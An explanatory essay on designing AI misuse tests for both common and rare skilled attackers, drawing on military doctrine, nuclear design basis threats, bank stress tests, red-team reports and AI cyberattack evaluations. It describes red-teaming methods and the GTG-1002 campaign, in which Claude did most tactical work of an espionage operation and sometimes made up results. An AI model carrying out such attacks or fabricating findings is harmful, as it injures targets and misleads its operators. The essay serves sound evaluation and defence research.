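# Testing AI safety against both the most likely and the most dangerous attackers

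## Likely and dangerous attackers: terms and a first example

An evaluation suite is a set of tests for judging whether an AI system is safe enough to release or keep in use. Developers run these suites on their own systems, and outside researchers and auditors sometimes do too. Some of the tests cover misuse, checking whether the system would help someone with a fraud, a break-in or a weapon. Testers cannot wait for real offenders, so they play the offender themselves, either live or with a stored list of prompts (the messages a user sends to the system).

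Testers can imitate the most common attackers, many of whom simply ask for what they want, or a rarer attacker with training, money and months to spend, whose one success could do more damage than all the others combined. A test suite full of plain requests gives little information about how a system would handle the patient expert, but one built around the expert can miss a weakness that thousands of ordinary users will find in the first week.

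### The vocabulary of misuse testing

A threat actor, or attacker, is a person or group who might misuse an AI system. Testers describe threat actors by skill, resources, patience and aim. A strategy is an attacker's general way of trying to get harmful help, such as asking outright or spreading a harmful project over many harmless-looking requests. A threat model is an explicit description of who attacks, with what means, by what path and to what harm; it is not an AI model. Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse, such as refusals trained into the system, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account bans.

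Testers measure the outcome in two main ways. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test in which the attacker gets what they asked for. Misuse uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with the tested system than with what is already available, such as a search engine, a library or an older AI model. An attack success rate can be high with almost no uplift if the system only recites what any textbook contains. Uplift can also be large when the success rate is low, because a system that refuses 99 attempts in 100 may still give a competent group the one step it was missing.

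The threshold for calling a harm severe is partly a matter of convention. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set the threshold for "extreme" risk at damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption of the social and political order. They proposed testing both for dangerous capabilities (what a system could do if misused) and for whether the system tends to use them harmfully, including whether it resists malicious users who try to access them. Very few evaluations at the time tested for harm on that scale, so coverage (the share of relevant attackers, strategies and harms that a suite tests) was poor for the gravest cases.

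Playing the attacker is called red teaming, a term with military origins. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. They also say that real attacks on AI systems are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, which is a reason not to fill a test suite with ingenious attacks. But a very unusual attack can still be the one that does the damage.

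### Two enemy courses of action

The terms "most likely" and "most dangerous" also come from the military, where intelligence staff apply them to the enemy's possible courses of action when preparing a commander for an operation. A course of action is a broad plan, such as holding a position, reinforcing it, attacking or withdrawing. *Joint Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment* (2014), American joint doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explains how to choose among them.

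The staff begin with what the enemy probably wants. They then list every course that the enemy's habits suggest, every course that recent activity points to, and every course that could seriously affect their own mission, even if it would be a poor choice by the enemy's own standards. A course stays on the list if it meets five criteria:

- it could achieve the enemy's aim;
- the enemy has the time, space and resources to carry it out;
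- the risk is one that the enemy would accept;
- it differs in substance from the other courses;
- it fits the enemy's known practice, with allowance for deliberate surprise.

The staff rank the surviving courses by how likely the enemy is to adopt them, and the top one is the most likely course. They also identify the most dangerous course, which is the one that would do the most harm to their own force or mission.

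The US Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019) asks staff to develop as many enemy courses of action as time allows and, "at a minimum", the most likely and the most dangerous. The commander then approves a plan best suited to the most likely course, with contingency options in case the enemy chooses differently. The same course can be both the most likely and the most dangerous. Which course is most dangerous depends largely on one's own plan, so it can change when the plan does. Something similar should hold for AI systems. If a developer adds a good filter against one attack strategy, a different strategy may become the most dangerous.

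The Army illustrates this with an example from *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, Ernest Swinton's story of a British platoon holding a river crossing in the Boer War. A Boer intelligence officer ranks the ways the British lieutenant might defend the crossing with his 50 soldiers from most to least likely. He ranks a defence from inside the riverbed last, which goes against all British doctrine. He keeps it on the list because it would be so dangerous to the Boers' mission, and he asks for scouts to check the riverbed. He needs only a little reconnaissance to account for this unlikely defence, and he does not have to build his whole plan around it.

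The Joint Chiefs' main historical example is the American landing on the Philippine island of Leyte in October 1944. In the terms of today's doctrine, Japan had four courses of action: defend the island with the troops already there, reinforce them, attack the landing with its fleet, or withdraw. American commanders expected the first. A naval attack was the most dangerous course and the only one that could fully achieve Japan's aims. The commanders thought it unlikely because the Japanese navy was so weak by then, but Japan chose it.

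Admiral Halsey, whose Third Fleet was covering the landing, learned of Japanese aircraft carriers to the north. He went after them as the gravest threat because three years of war had taught him that carriers mattered most. But these carriers had hardly any trained aircrew left and were a decoy. While Halsey chased them, the main Japanese surface force came through the San Bernardino Strait, which he had left uncovered, and met a group of small escort carriers and destroyers. The Japanese force turned back after two and a half hours of fighting, mistakenly believing it had sunk much larger ships.

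The commanders who prepared for what they expected were surprised. The admiral who sent everything against what he took for the worst threat had picked the wrong one, and he left the approach behind him unguarded. One battle, chosen to teach a method, is weak evidence that the method works, and the Joint Chiefs warn that careless use of it leads to pitfalls. But the case makes it hard to believe that preparing for either the most likely or the most dangerous attack can replace preparing for the other, or that past experience alone will identify the most dangerous one.

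The analogy with AI misuse is limited because a fleet commits to one main plan at a time, so "most likely" refers to the plan it has the highest chance of choosing. A public AI system faces many attackers at once. Some will ask plainly for what they want, and a few may run a patient campaign in the same week. For a developer, "most likely" therefore means most frequent, and the same system can face both the common strategy and the dangerous one.

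### Frequency, success and harm

When people call an attack "serious", they tend to conflate how often attackers try it, how often it succeeds, and how much harm it does when it succeeds. An attack strategy can be high on one of these measures and low on the others.

Suppose, using invented figures, that people send a system a million crude requests for help with petty fraud in a year. One in a hundred works, and each success costs a victim $100, for a total of $1 million in damage. In the same year, two skilled groups each run a long campaign against the system. Their strategy works half the time, and each success does $1 billion of damage. The expected damage from the campaigns is $1 billion, a thousand times that of the fraud, although they make up only about two in a million attempts. The crude request is the most likely strategy, and the campaign is the most dangerous. Here "dangerous"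 refers to the harm a strategy does if it succeeds, so the campaign would still be the most dangerous strategy if it rarely succeeded, though its expected damage would be lower.

An attack success rate measures only part of the middle quantity. It is the share of attempts in which the attacker obtained the help. Whether anyone then comes to harm depends on what the attacker does next, and Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. A strategy's rarity is also weak evidence of how well it works. It may be rare because it does not work, or because few people have the skill to try it, in which case it may work very well.

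The definition of "most dangerous" also needs a limit, and the military criterion of feasibility provides one. The most dangerous strategy is the one that would do the most harm if it succeeded, among those that an attacker could carry out. Without this limit, the test would have to include an attacker with unlimited money, time and inside help, who could bribe staff, steal the system or build another one without safeguards. Every system would fail against such an attacker, so the result could not help anyone choose between two systems or improve either. The US Army applies the same limit because analysts who overstate the threat use up time and resources that the commander needs.

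It is also easy to rule out too much. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts not to rule out a course until they have considered everything the enemy might do to make up for a shortage, and to allow for desperation. At Leyte the Japanese navy really was weak, but Japan still found a use for its empty carriers. Whoever sets the limit for an AI system has to make similar judgements about attackers' budgets, expertise and time, and will sometimes get them wrong. Nuclear regulators have long written down such judgements as a "design basis threat", the attacker that a site must be able to withstand. The next section explains how they do this.

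### A suite of 1,000 prompts

A hypothetical suite of 1,000 prompts shows what happens when testers include both kinds of attacker but report a single figure. Of these prompts, 990 copy common requests and succeed 1% of the time, for an average of 9.9 successes per run. The other ten copy steps in a skilled campaign and succeed 60% of the time, for an average of 6. The total is 15.9 successes in 1,000 attempts, an attack success rate of about 1.6%.

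Nobody could infer the skilled prompts' 60% success rate from the 1.6% average. A system that failed on 1.6% of the common prompts and 1.6% of the skilled ones would have the same score but be far safer to release. The campaign can only move the average between 1.0%, if none of the ten skilled prompts work, and 2.0%, if all ten do. A developer who halved the success rate of the common requests would lower the average from 1.6% to 1.1% and could truthfully announce that attacks now succeed about a third less often, even though the campaign would work as well as before.

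The problem is that each kind of prompt is weighted by its share of the total, and common requests make up 99%. That might roughly match how often people try each strategy (though one attempt in a hundred is probably far too many for a real campaign), but it doesn't account for harm. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes the general point that mean performance does not summarise what a safety researcher needs to know when a few outcomes are vastly worse than the rest. On that view, a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, since a claim of safety has to rule those out. In a pilot check of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results. With such a small sample and a single coder, that is only a rough indication of current practice.

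Reporting the 1% and the 60% separately would be a clear improvement and would take no extra work, but the 60% would still be uncertain. Even if the ten prompts were independent trials, six successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83%. The prompts are not independent, because all ten copy the same campaign, and another skilled group might work quite differently.

A suite meant to cover both attackers therefore still faces three problems, and each case in the following sections bears on at least one of them. Somebody has to specify the severe strategy by deciding who the attacker is, what resources they have and what they want, with few past examples to go by. The Joint Chiefs open their chapter on enemy courses with the Prussian field marshal Moltke's remark that the enemy always has three courses open to him and usually takes the fourth.

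Testers then have to imitate the strategy or, if they can't, estimate how often it would succeed. Ten fixed prompts are a poor imitation of an attacker who reads each answer and adapts the next request to it. Hiring experts to play the attacker is slow and expensive, and for some harms no responsible tester would carry the attack through to the end. Testers can instead estimate the rate of a rare failure statistically from milder or more frequent ones, but this requires its own assumptions.

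The remaining problem is how to report the severe result beside the common one. Reporting the two figures separately helps, but whoever decides on release must still weigh a fairly precise 1% from 990 prompts against an imprecise 60% from ten, when the harms behind them may differ by a factor of millions. A later section works through a full scoring example.

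## How nuclear regulators define the attacker a site must withstand

A design basis threat is a written description of the attackers a nuclear site must withstand. It covers their skills, their equipment and any help from insiders. The operator plans its defences around these attackers, and the regulator checks the plan with a mock attack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants, has had such descriptions in its regulations since 1979. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security, recommends them to other countries. According to the IAEA's *Design Basis Threat Helps Strengthen Physical Protection Systems*, a design basis threat helps make defences effective without overdesigning them.

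The current American rule, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes attackers who have military training, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to target. They may come as one group or several. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may bring a vehicle bomb by land or water. An employee may give them information, disable alarms or join the fighting. The rule also covers cyber attacks. It doesn't give the number of attackers. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains that the specific details are in restricted documents, which the agency can update without rewriting the rule. The public can therefore see what kind of attacker a plant must withstand without the rule revealing what force would exceed that standard.

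### From intelligence reports to a written attacker

The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) describes the method step by step. A government first gathers what its intelligence services, police, armed forces and plant operators know about possible attackers, and rates how much it trusts each source. For each threat, analysts consider 20 attributes, including persistence, funding, planning skill and willingness to die. They also consider credible abilities that no attacker has yet shown, and attackers who might work in stages over a long period. The guide warns that defences designed only for known threats may fail against future ones.

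Analysts then shorten the list. They can drop a group that could not cause an unacceptable release of radiation, but they may not drop one on the grounds that the site's present defences would stop it. The operator might later remove those defences if the written threat no longer required them. The guide also advises caution about dropping a highly capable group for an apparent lack of motive. Analysts record the reason for each exclusion so that they can reconsider it when new information arrives.

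The next step in the guide is to combine the remaining groups into a few types of attacker. Each type should have a combination of attributes that could realistically occur in one adversary. For example, if one group has fifty fighters, another has a nuclear engineer and a third has a friend on the night shift, an attacker with all three would resemble none of the groups.

Policy considerations come in only after that. A government may raise the attacker's assumed abilities to allow for poor intelligence or future change, or lower them because the extra protection would cost society too much. It adapts the result to the particular site and consults the other agencies and those affected before making it final.

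The government also has to decide how capable an attacker must be before the state, rather than the operator, takes the lead in protecting the site and responding to an attack. The operator may still have to help above that level. The IAEA suggests reviewing the whole assessment regularly, for example every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after an attack elsewhere or a change at the site.

This process takes money and expertise, so the guide recommends it mainly for sites where an attack could have severe consequences, or where the intelligence is too uncertain to justify a simpler method. For less dangerous material, a regulator can write a more general threat statement and use it to prescribe a standard set of protective measures, which operators follow without seeing the threat information.

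### What changed after September 2001

The NRC added a vehicle bomb to its design basis threat after two incidents in 1993, the bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant. In April 2003 it ordered plants to prepare for more attackers, a wider range of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, describes how the NRC's threat analysts arrived at these changes. They asked who had used a given weapon or tactic, how often, against what sort of target, and whether in a stable country or a war zone. They based the number of attackers partly on the size of terrorist cells worldwide. They rejected a larger number because a larger cell would be more likely to be caught before it could strike.

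In 2005 Congress told the NRC to revise the rule and consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams and threats from the air. The 2007 rule made explicit that several groups might attack from several directions, and added waterborne bombs and cyber attacks.

Some members of the public wanted the number of attackers to match the 19 hijackers of September 2001. The NRC disagreed, citing an official report that counted four separate but coordinated hijackings, though it acknowledged that the FBI had counted one act of terrorism by four teams. The same event can therefore support a figure of four or five attackers or of 19, depending on what counts as one attack. The NRC based its own figure on a wider analysis of hundreds of attacks, including the few very large ones, but that analysis still required judgements about what to count as one attack.

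About 820 of the 919 comments on the draft rule asked for steel barriers or similar shields against aircraft. The NRC left air attacks out of the design basis threat because active defence would need military weapons, and it assigned that defence to other parts of the federal government. Plants still had to prepare to limit the damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) records that a 2009 rule also required procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats.

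The point where responsibility passes from the operator to the state is less clear than the IAEA's guide suggests. Several commenters asked the NRC to say exactly where the operator's responsibility ended, and it replied that a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable. It preferred to have plants, police and federal agencies plan together. This has some merit, since guards shouldn't stop fighting when there are more attackers than their plan assumed. But if the boundary is vague, each side can assume that the other has prepared for the hardest case.

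### Testing by mock attack

Since 2005, federal law has required American plants to hold "force-on-force" exercises every three years (Congressional Research Service, 2006). A professional team tries to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation, using only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. An inspection usually includes three mock attacks over three days, with laser equipment simulating the gunfire.

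One plant performed poorly in an inspection that GAO staff observed. Some or all of the attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises, and in two of them attackers reached their targets, although it was unclear whether the guards had "killed" them first. In those two exercises, guards left their outside posts once they had accounted for as many attackers as the design basis threat included, so a breach in the perimeter was uncovered. The plant told GAO that it spent another $37 million on security over the next six months, and NRC officials judged that it defended itself adequately in a second inspection.

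The guards' mistake shows the danger of a test with known limits. They knew how many attackers the test allowed, and they used that knowledge in a way that would have been disastrous against a larger force. More broadly, GAO says that a plant designed around the written threat can defend itself only to the extent that a real attack resembles that threat. The NRC had recently approved a voluntary exercise with attackers stronger than the design basis threat, for plants that had clearly won their first two exercises.

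The exercises were artificial in other ways. Plants learned the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, and attacks typically began soon after the agreed start time. During one safety check, an employee's gestures may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would go for that evening. Exercises also ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so a plant with strong outer defences might never find out whether its inner ones worked. These conditions would tend to make plants look better prepared than they were, or leave weaknesses undiscovered.

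### Who decides how strong the attacker is

The main criticism of the American system is that the nuclear industry, which pays for the defences, can influence how strong an attacker those defences must withstand. The 2003 revision gives this some support. The NRC's threat analysts sent a draft to the industry and other interested parties while they were still assessing the intelligence. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, and the analysts reduced it to the size the group had proposed. They also removed several weapons the group had objected to. The institute had estimated that defending against one proposed weapon would cost $1 million to $7 million per site initially, plus up to $2 million a year.

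The NRC's analysts still included in the design basis threat an employee who uses violence to help the attackers, although the industry estimated that the extra staff would cost $5 million per site per year. The commissioners who head the agency later allowed plants to treat such an employee as less likely if they screened and monitored their staff. The commissioners also removed two weapons that the analysts had recommended including, even though GAO considered the intelligence for including them strong. The Department of Energy, which runs comparable sites, included weapons in its own design basis threat that the NRC left out.

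NRC officials told GAO that the analysts made their changes because of further study of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not because of the industry's objections. The agency had consulted the industry during the analysis to move faster after September 2001, and has since returned to consulting it afterwards. In 2007 the NRC replied that the law forbids it to consider economic factors when deciding what protection is adequate, and that it had not done so when writing that year's rule. It said its limit was the largest attacker that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against with the weapons it may legally use. It also argued that detailed criteria would restrict the commissioners' judgement too much.

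That reply leaves much of the 2003 revision unexplained. GAO found that the analysts had adopted changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. One commissioner told GAO that he had supported including a weapon because he thought the defence against it was affordable, which suggests that cost affected at least one vote. GAO claimed only that the process created an opportunity for industry influence and the appearance of it. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further and called the influence inappropriate (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*). The public record doesn't settle how much difference industry influence made, partly because the details of the threat are secret.

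GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's views, so that the analysts could describe the threat without hearing from those who would pay for the defences. It also wanted the commissioners to adopt explicit criteria for deciding which of an attacker's abilities to leave out. The commissioners could still choose a weaker attacker than the analysts had recommended, but both changes would make it easier to see that they had done so and why.

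### Two scenarios for banks, and tests that start from failure

Bank supervisors also have to decide how bad an event their institutions should survive. Each year the US Federal Reserve publishes a baseline scenario, close to what economic forecasters expect, and a "severely adverse" scenario, a hypothetical deep recession. In the 2024 severely adverse scenario, unemployment reached 10% and house prices fell by 36%. The Fed's test estimates each large bank's losses and remaining capital. The European Banking Authority runs a similar test and publishes every tested bank's results under both its baseline and adverse scenarios, so readers can see whether a bank with enough capital for an ordinary year would fall short in a bad one.

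A severe scenario can still test for the wrong danger. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. In the years before, the Federal Reserve's severe stress-test scenarios had assumed low or falling rates, as is usual in a recession. The bank was not yet subject to the stress test, but those scenarios would not have tested its main weakness, its exposure to rising rates.

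Reverse stress testing, which British regulators began requiring after the 2008 financial crisis, works backwards from failure. A bank assumes that its business has become unviable and asks what could have caused this. Staff might start from "we cannot pay our depositors" and trace this back to sudden withdrawals, then to losses that frightened depositors, and then to a rise in interest rates. They don't have to guess the right scenario in advance. But the method gives no probabilities, and imaginative staff can always find another way for a bank to fail, so they still have to judge which scenarios are plausible enough to prepare for.

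### What carries over to AI systems

An AI developer could define its severe attacker in the same way, for example as three people with relevant degrees, ordinary accounts, $100,000 and six months, but no help from inside the company. If testers playing these attackers fail, the developer can claim that the system withstood an attacker of that strength, and outsiders can debate whether the attacker was strong enough. The developer could report this result beside the one for common misuse, as the European bank tests do with their two scenarios. It could also run a reverse test by assuming that a skilled group had obtained seriously harmful help from the system and asking which safeguards must have failed together.

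The rule about responsibility is harder to copy. An AI developer might reasonably decide that it can't withstand a foreign intelligence service, but calling that attacker "out of scope" doesn't make anyone else responsible for stopping it. The developer would have to name the government body it expects to deal with the threat, and that body would have to agree. The NRC's dispute over boundaries suggests that even an agreement like this could leave gaps.

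Navaie sees limits to borrowing numerical targets from older safety fields. Aviation regulators use a design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but AI alignment lacks the failure records, well-defined failures and stable conditions needed to make such a figure meaningful. Navaie keeps the principle that a safety claim needs stronger evidence the worse and less reversible its failure would be. Applied to misuse, this principle would require more evidence about the skilled attacker than about the petty fraudster, even though the skilled attacker is rarer.

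A review every 12 to 18 months makes sense for a nuclear plant, which changes slowly, but an AI developer may release several models in that time, each with new abilities. The IAEA also provides for an extra review after a significant change at a site. This is a better precedent for AI, where a new model or a major new tool would be a sensible trigger.

Attackers can also rehearse much more easily against an AI system than against a nuclear plant, which they can't raid repeatedly to find out which entrance works. A person misusing an AI system can reword a refused request and try again, and can open another account if the developer closes the first. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer may never see the attempts. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made a thousand of them would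 have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers can also repeat simple attacks easily, so a developer can run many more tests than the three mock assaults a nuclear plant faces every three years. But few people have the skills to play the severe attacker, and they can't rehearse a six-month campaign quickly.

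## Tests built from recorded attacks

Testers who can't rehearse a six-month campaign can still learn from campaigns that real attackers have run. Cybersecurity has plenty of records of real attacks, because security companies reconstruct break-ins for their clients and AI developers investigate the accounts they ban. The NRC's analysts relied on similar evidence. A test based on a recorded attack is also easier to justify, because the attacker it models was real.

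### The case for realism

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. They found that basic attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Many academics study attacks that use a model's internal calculations to find the most effective input. These attacks take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't allow. Bypasses that people write by hand circulate far more widely online.

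Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to try simple techniques first and to attack the whole product, because real attackers are more likely to do the same. In one operation, the weak point was outdated video software that was separate from the AI model. Testers who only sent prompts to the model would not have found it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft don't recommend relying on past attacks alone. They start with the harm that could follow, given what a system can do and where people use it, and then work back to the ways an attacker might cause it, much as banks do in a reverse stress test. They also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark measures harms that people recognised when they wrote it, while a new capability can bring harms that no existing dataset covers.

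They explain that attackers prefer simple methods because bypassing most models' safeguards currently takes little effort, which gives few attackers a reason to put more effort into better methods. If that is right, recorded attacks are simple partly because safeguards were weak at the time. A developer who blocks the simple methods should expect the remaining attackers to be better equipped than those in the records.

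Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly for realism in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, a position paper without experiments. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. They say that much published red teaming addresses the wrong problems, and that researchers should start from a realistic threat model and the safety rules of a particular product. To judge whether a threat model is realistic, they ask who is hostile, what that person wants and why, how many such attackers there are, what computing power they have, how much of the model they can inspect, and whether they can keep trying.

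A developer who hosts a model can fix weaknesses and ban users, so Wang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has unlimited, undisguised attempts. With an open-weight model, testers should assume that the attacker can retrain it, which is generally enough to break its safeguards. Wang and colleagues also want more chatbot tests that run over a whole conversation, because models trained to resist single-message attacks often fail over several messages.

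These questions apply equally to a rare attacker, since a funded group with six months to work also has motives, resources and some access. Wang and colleagues accept that bans and monitoring may be enough when harm builds up over many requests, but not when a single answer could be catastrophic. Even so, testers can easily treat "realistic" as if it meant "common", because they have the most evidence about common attackers.

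Wang and colleagues also warn against trusting scores. A red team that finds one bypass and stops will report that 100% of its attacks succeeded. If it also tries 99 attacks that don't work, it will report 1%, although the system has the same weaknesses. Like the average in the suite of 1,000 prompts, a red team's success rate depends on which attempts the testers chose to include.

### From 12,000 attempts to 50 challenges

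*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) shows in detail how to turn records of attacks into tests. The Google DeepMind researchers began with over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence group had catalogued. Most of the examples they list are requests for research or coding help, such as looking up published software flaws. They combined this catalogue with a public list of major incidents and case files from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company.

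They sorted this material with a standard model of a cyberattack, the attack chain, which has seven stages:

- reconnaissance, or studying the target;
- weaponisation, or preparing the tools;
- delivery of the tools to the target;
- exploitation of a weakness there;
- installation, which gives the attacker a lasting foothold;
- command and control, or directing the tools from outside;
- actions on objectives, such as stealing data or causing damage.

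Rodriguez and colleagues then chose seven typical attacks by how common they were, how much damage they could do and how much AI might help. The seven are phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two common attacks on websites, and attacks through software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. The last kind usually takes an advanced attacker, but it is on the list because severity counted as well as frequency. The three criteria can conflict, and Rodriguez and colleagues give no formula for weighing them.

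Next they looked for the stages of an attack that take the most effort. They argue that AI's main danger here is that it could make easy what used to take rare experts or months of work, so a test should concentrate on the hardest stages. They drew a first list of these bottlenecks from the Mandiant files. To check it, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the effort behind thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020.

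Each expert took two attacks and estimated the working days and money that each stage would require. They assumed that a Google security expert of median skill would carry out the attack without AI tools. Seven attacks received two estimates, and six received one that a second expert reviewed. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the working days into dollars at a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

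| Stage | Attacks (of 13) in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

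The shares must be averages over all thirteen attacks, since they add up to about 100% and four of them are below the 10% threshold. Rodriguez and colleagues emphasise weaponisation and reconnaissance, which have the largest shares. In dollars, though, the most expensive stage is the last, actions on objectives, and only because of SolarWinds. Without that attack, the stage's average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500. Leaving out an outlier makes sense when describing a typical attack, but someone designing a test for the most dangerous attacker would want to know why that one case cost so much.

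The estimates also depend on who does the work. A stage that takes a Google expert two days may be impossible for an amateur, so AI could help amateurs most at stages that look quick in this table.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental Google model, on 50 challenges from the library of Pattern Labs, a security-testing company. Because the library is private, the model was unlikely to have seen the challenges in training. In each one, it had to find a hidden piece of text using at most 30 commands. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones, and one of the 12 hard ones.

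The model's success rate also varied by skill, from 40% at avoiding detection and 30% at developing malware to 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting weaknesses. Earlier evaluations had concentrated on exploitation and largely neglected evasion. With 50 challenges spread over four skills, a few more solutions would change these rates considerably. Still, the result supports using attack records to decide what to test, since evaluators who tested only exploitation would have missed what the model did best.

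Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could make attackers faster and let them attack more targets, but would not give them breakthrough abilities. That conclusion needed some judgement, because the framework is meant to score how much cheaper a model makes an attack, but the published results are mainly success rates. Solving 40% of the evasion challenges doesn't translate into a particular saving.

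### What the records leave out

Investigators can only record the attacks they detect. Google sees what people do with Gemini and what Mandiant finds at its clients, while other developers see only what happens on their own services. Private use of open-weight models may go unseen. Careful attackers are also harder to catch, so the records probably understate how skilled attackers are. The thirteen attacks in the expert survey avoid some of this bias because they did so much damage that they became public, but successful espionage can remain secret for years.

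Rare attacks can be missing by chance even when detection is perfect. In the invented example of fraud and skilled campaigns, about two in a million attempts were skilled campaigns. A random sample of 12,000 attempts would have about a 2% chance of including at least one. If a sample of that size contained no attacks of a given kind, their true rate could still be as high as 1 in 4,000 at the 95% confidence level, or 250 in a million attempts. Google's 12,000 records aren't a random sample, so this limit doesn't strictly apply to them.

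Records also can't include a strategy that has only just become possible. This matters more for AI misuse than for most crime, because each new model can give the same attackers new options.

### Would the records have suggested GTG-1002?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and identified as Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group used Claude to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving.

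The group used mostly standard, freely available tools, and its main innovation was the system that coordinated them. The operators divided the work into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude sometimes made up results, including credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its findings. This account comes from one company, which could see only the group's use of its own models.

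Some of this was foreseeable. Rodriguez and colleagues had listed autonomous attack agents as a risk in March 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published that August, had described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the same programming tool, though people still directed the operation closely. Anthropic's evaluations also showed that models' cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. From this evidence, someone could reasonably have guessed that a well-resourced group would soon hand most of an operation over to an AI system.

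Testers would have had more trouble guessing when an attack like GTG-1002's would happen. Anthropic had both the misuse records and the capability tests, and expected the trend to continue, but the speed of the change still surprised it. A suite that copied only the recorded cases would have simulated a person who used AI at one stage after another. To include GTG-1002, testers would have had to combine the records with a forecast of what the models would soon be able to do.

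Analysts can record every step of an attack and still miss what makes it dangerous, so more records wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies 13,873 observed actions with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gives each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100. The median attacker used AI for 16 techniques. GTG-1002 received the maximum score but used AI for only 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers, and several low-risk attackers used it for more.

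Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the way GTG-1002 linked its techniques into one largely automatic operation, which the catalogue has no category for. A test suite that copied the frequencies in their data would have much the same gap. Moving between machines inside a network was the clearest sign of a high-risk attacker, but it made up only 0.7% of the recorded actions. A suite of 1,000 tests would therefore include seven for it, and none of the 1,000 would have to check whether the model could connect the stages by itself. The risk scores are Anthropic's own and include judgements about impact, so they don't independently prove that GTG-1002 was the most dangerous attacker. Even so, it would have been hard to pick out from a table of technique counts alone.

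The strategy spread well beyond state groups in about a year. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described similar automated operations by every class of attacker the company had investigated, including financially motivated criminals and at least one politically motivated hacker. Anthropic notes that its published cases are the most notable ones and not typical misuse, so they can't show how common the strategy has become. Testers who wait for a strategy to become common before adding it to their suite will have no test for it while only the most capable attackers are using it.

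### Simulating a whole operation

Testers can also give a model a network and a goal and see how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" for such tests. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average.

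The same model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, which test separate skills. The result for the whole operation would be hard to predict from that figure. If each of the 32 steps had an independent 73% chance of success, a complete attack would succeed about once in 24,000 attempts. But the steps vary in difficulty, and a model may be able to retry a failed step. Testers who want to know whether a model can carry out a whole attack therefore need to test it on a whole attack.

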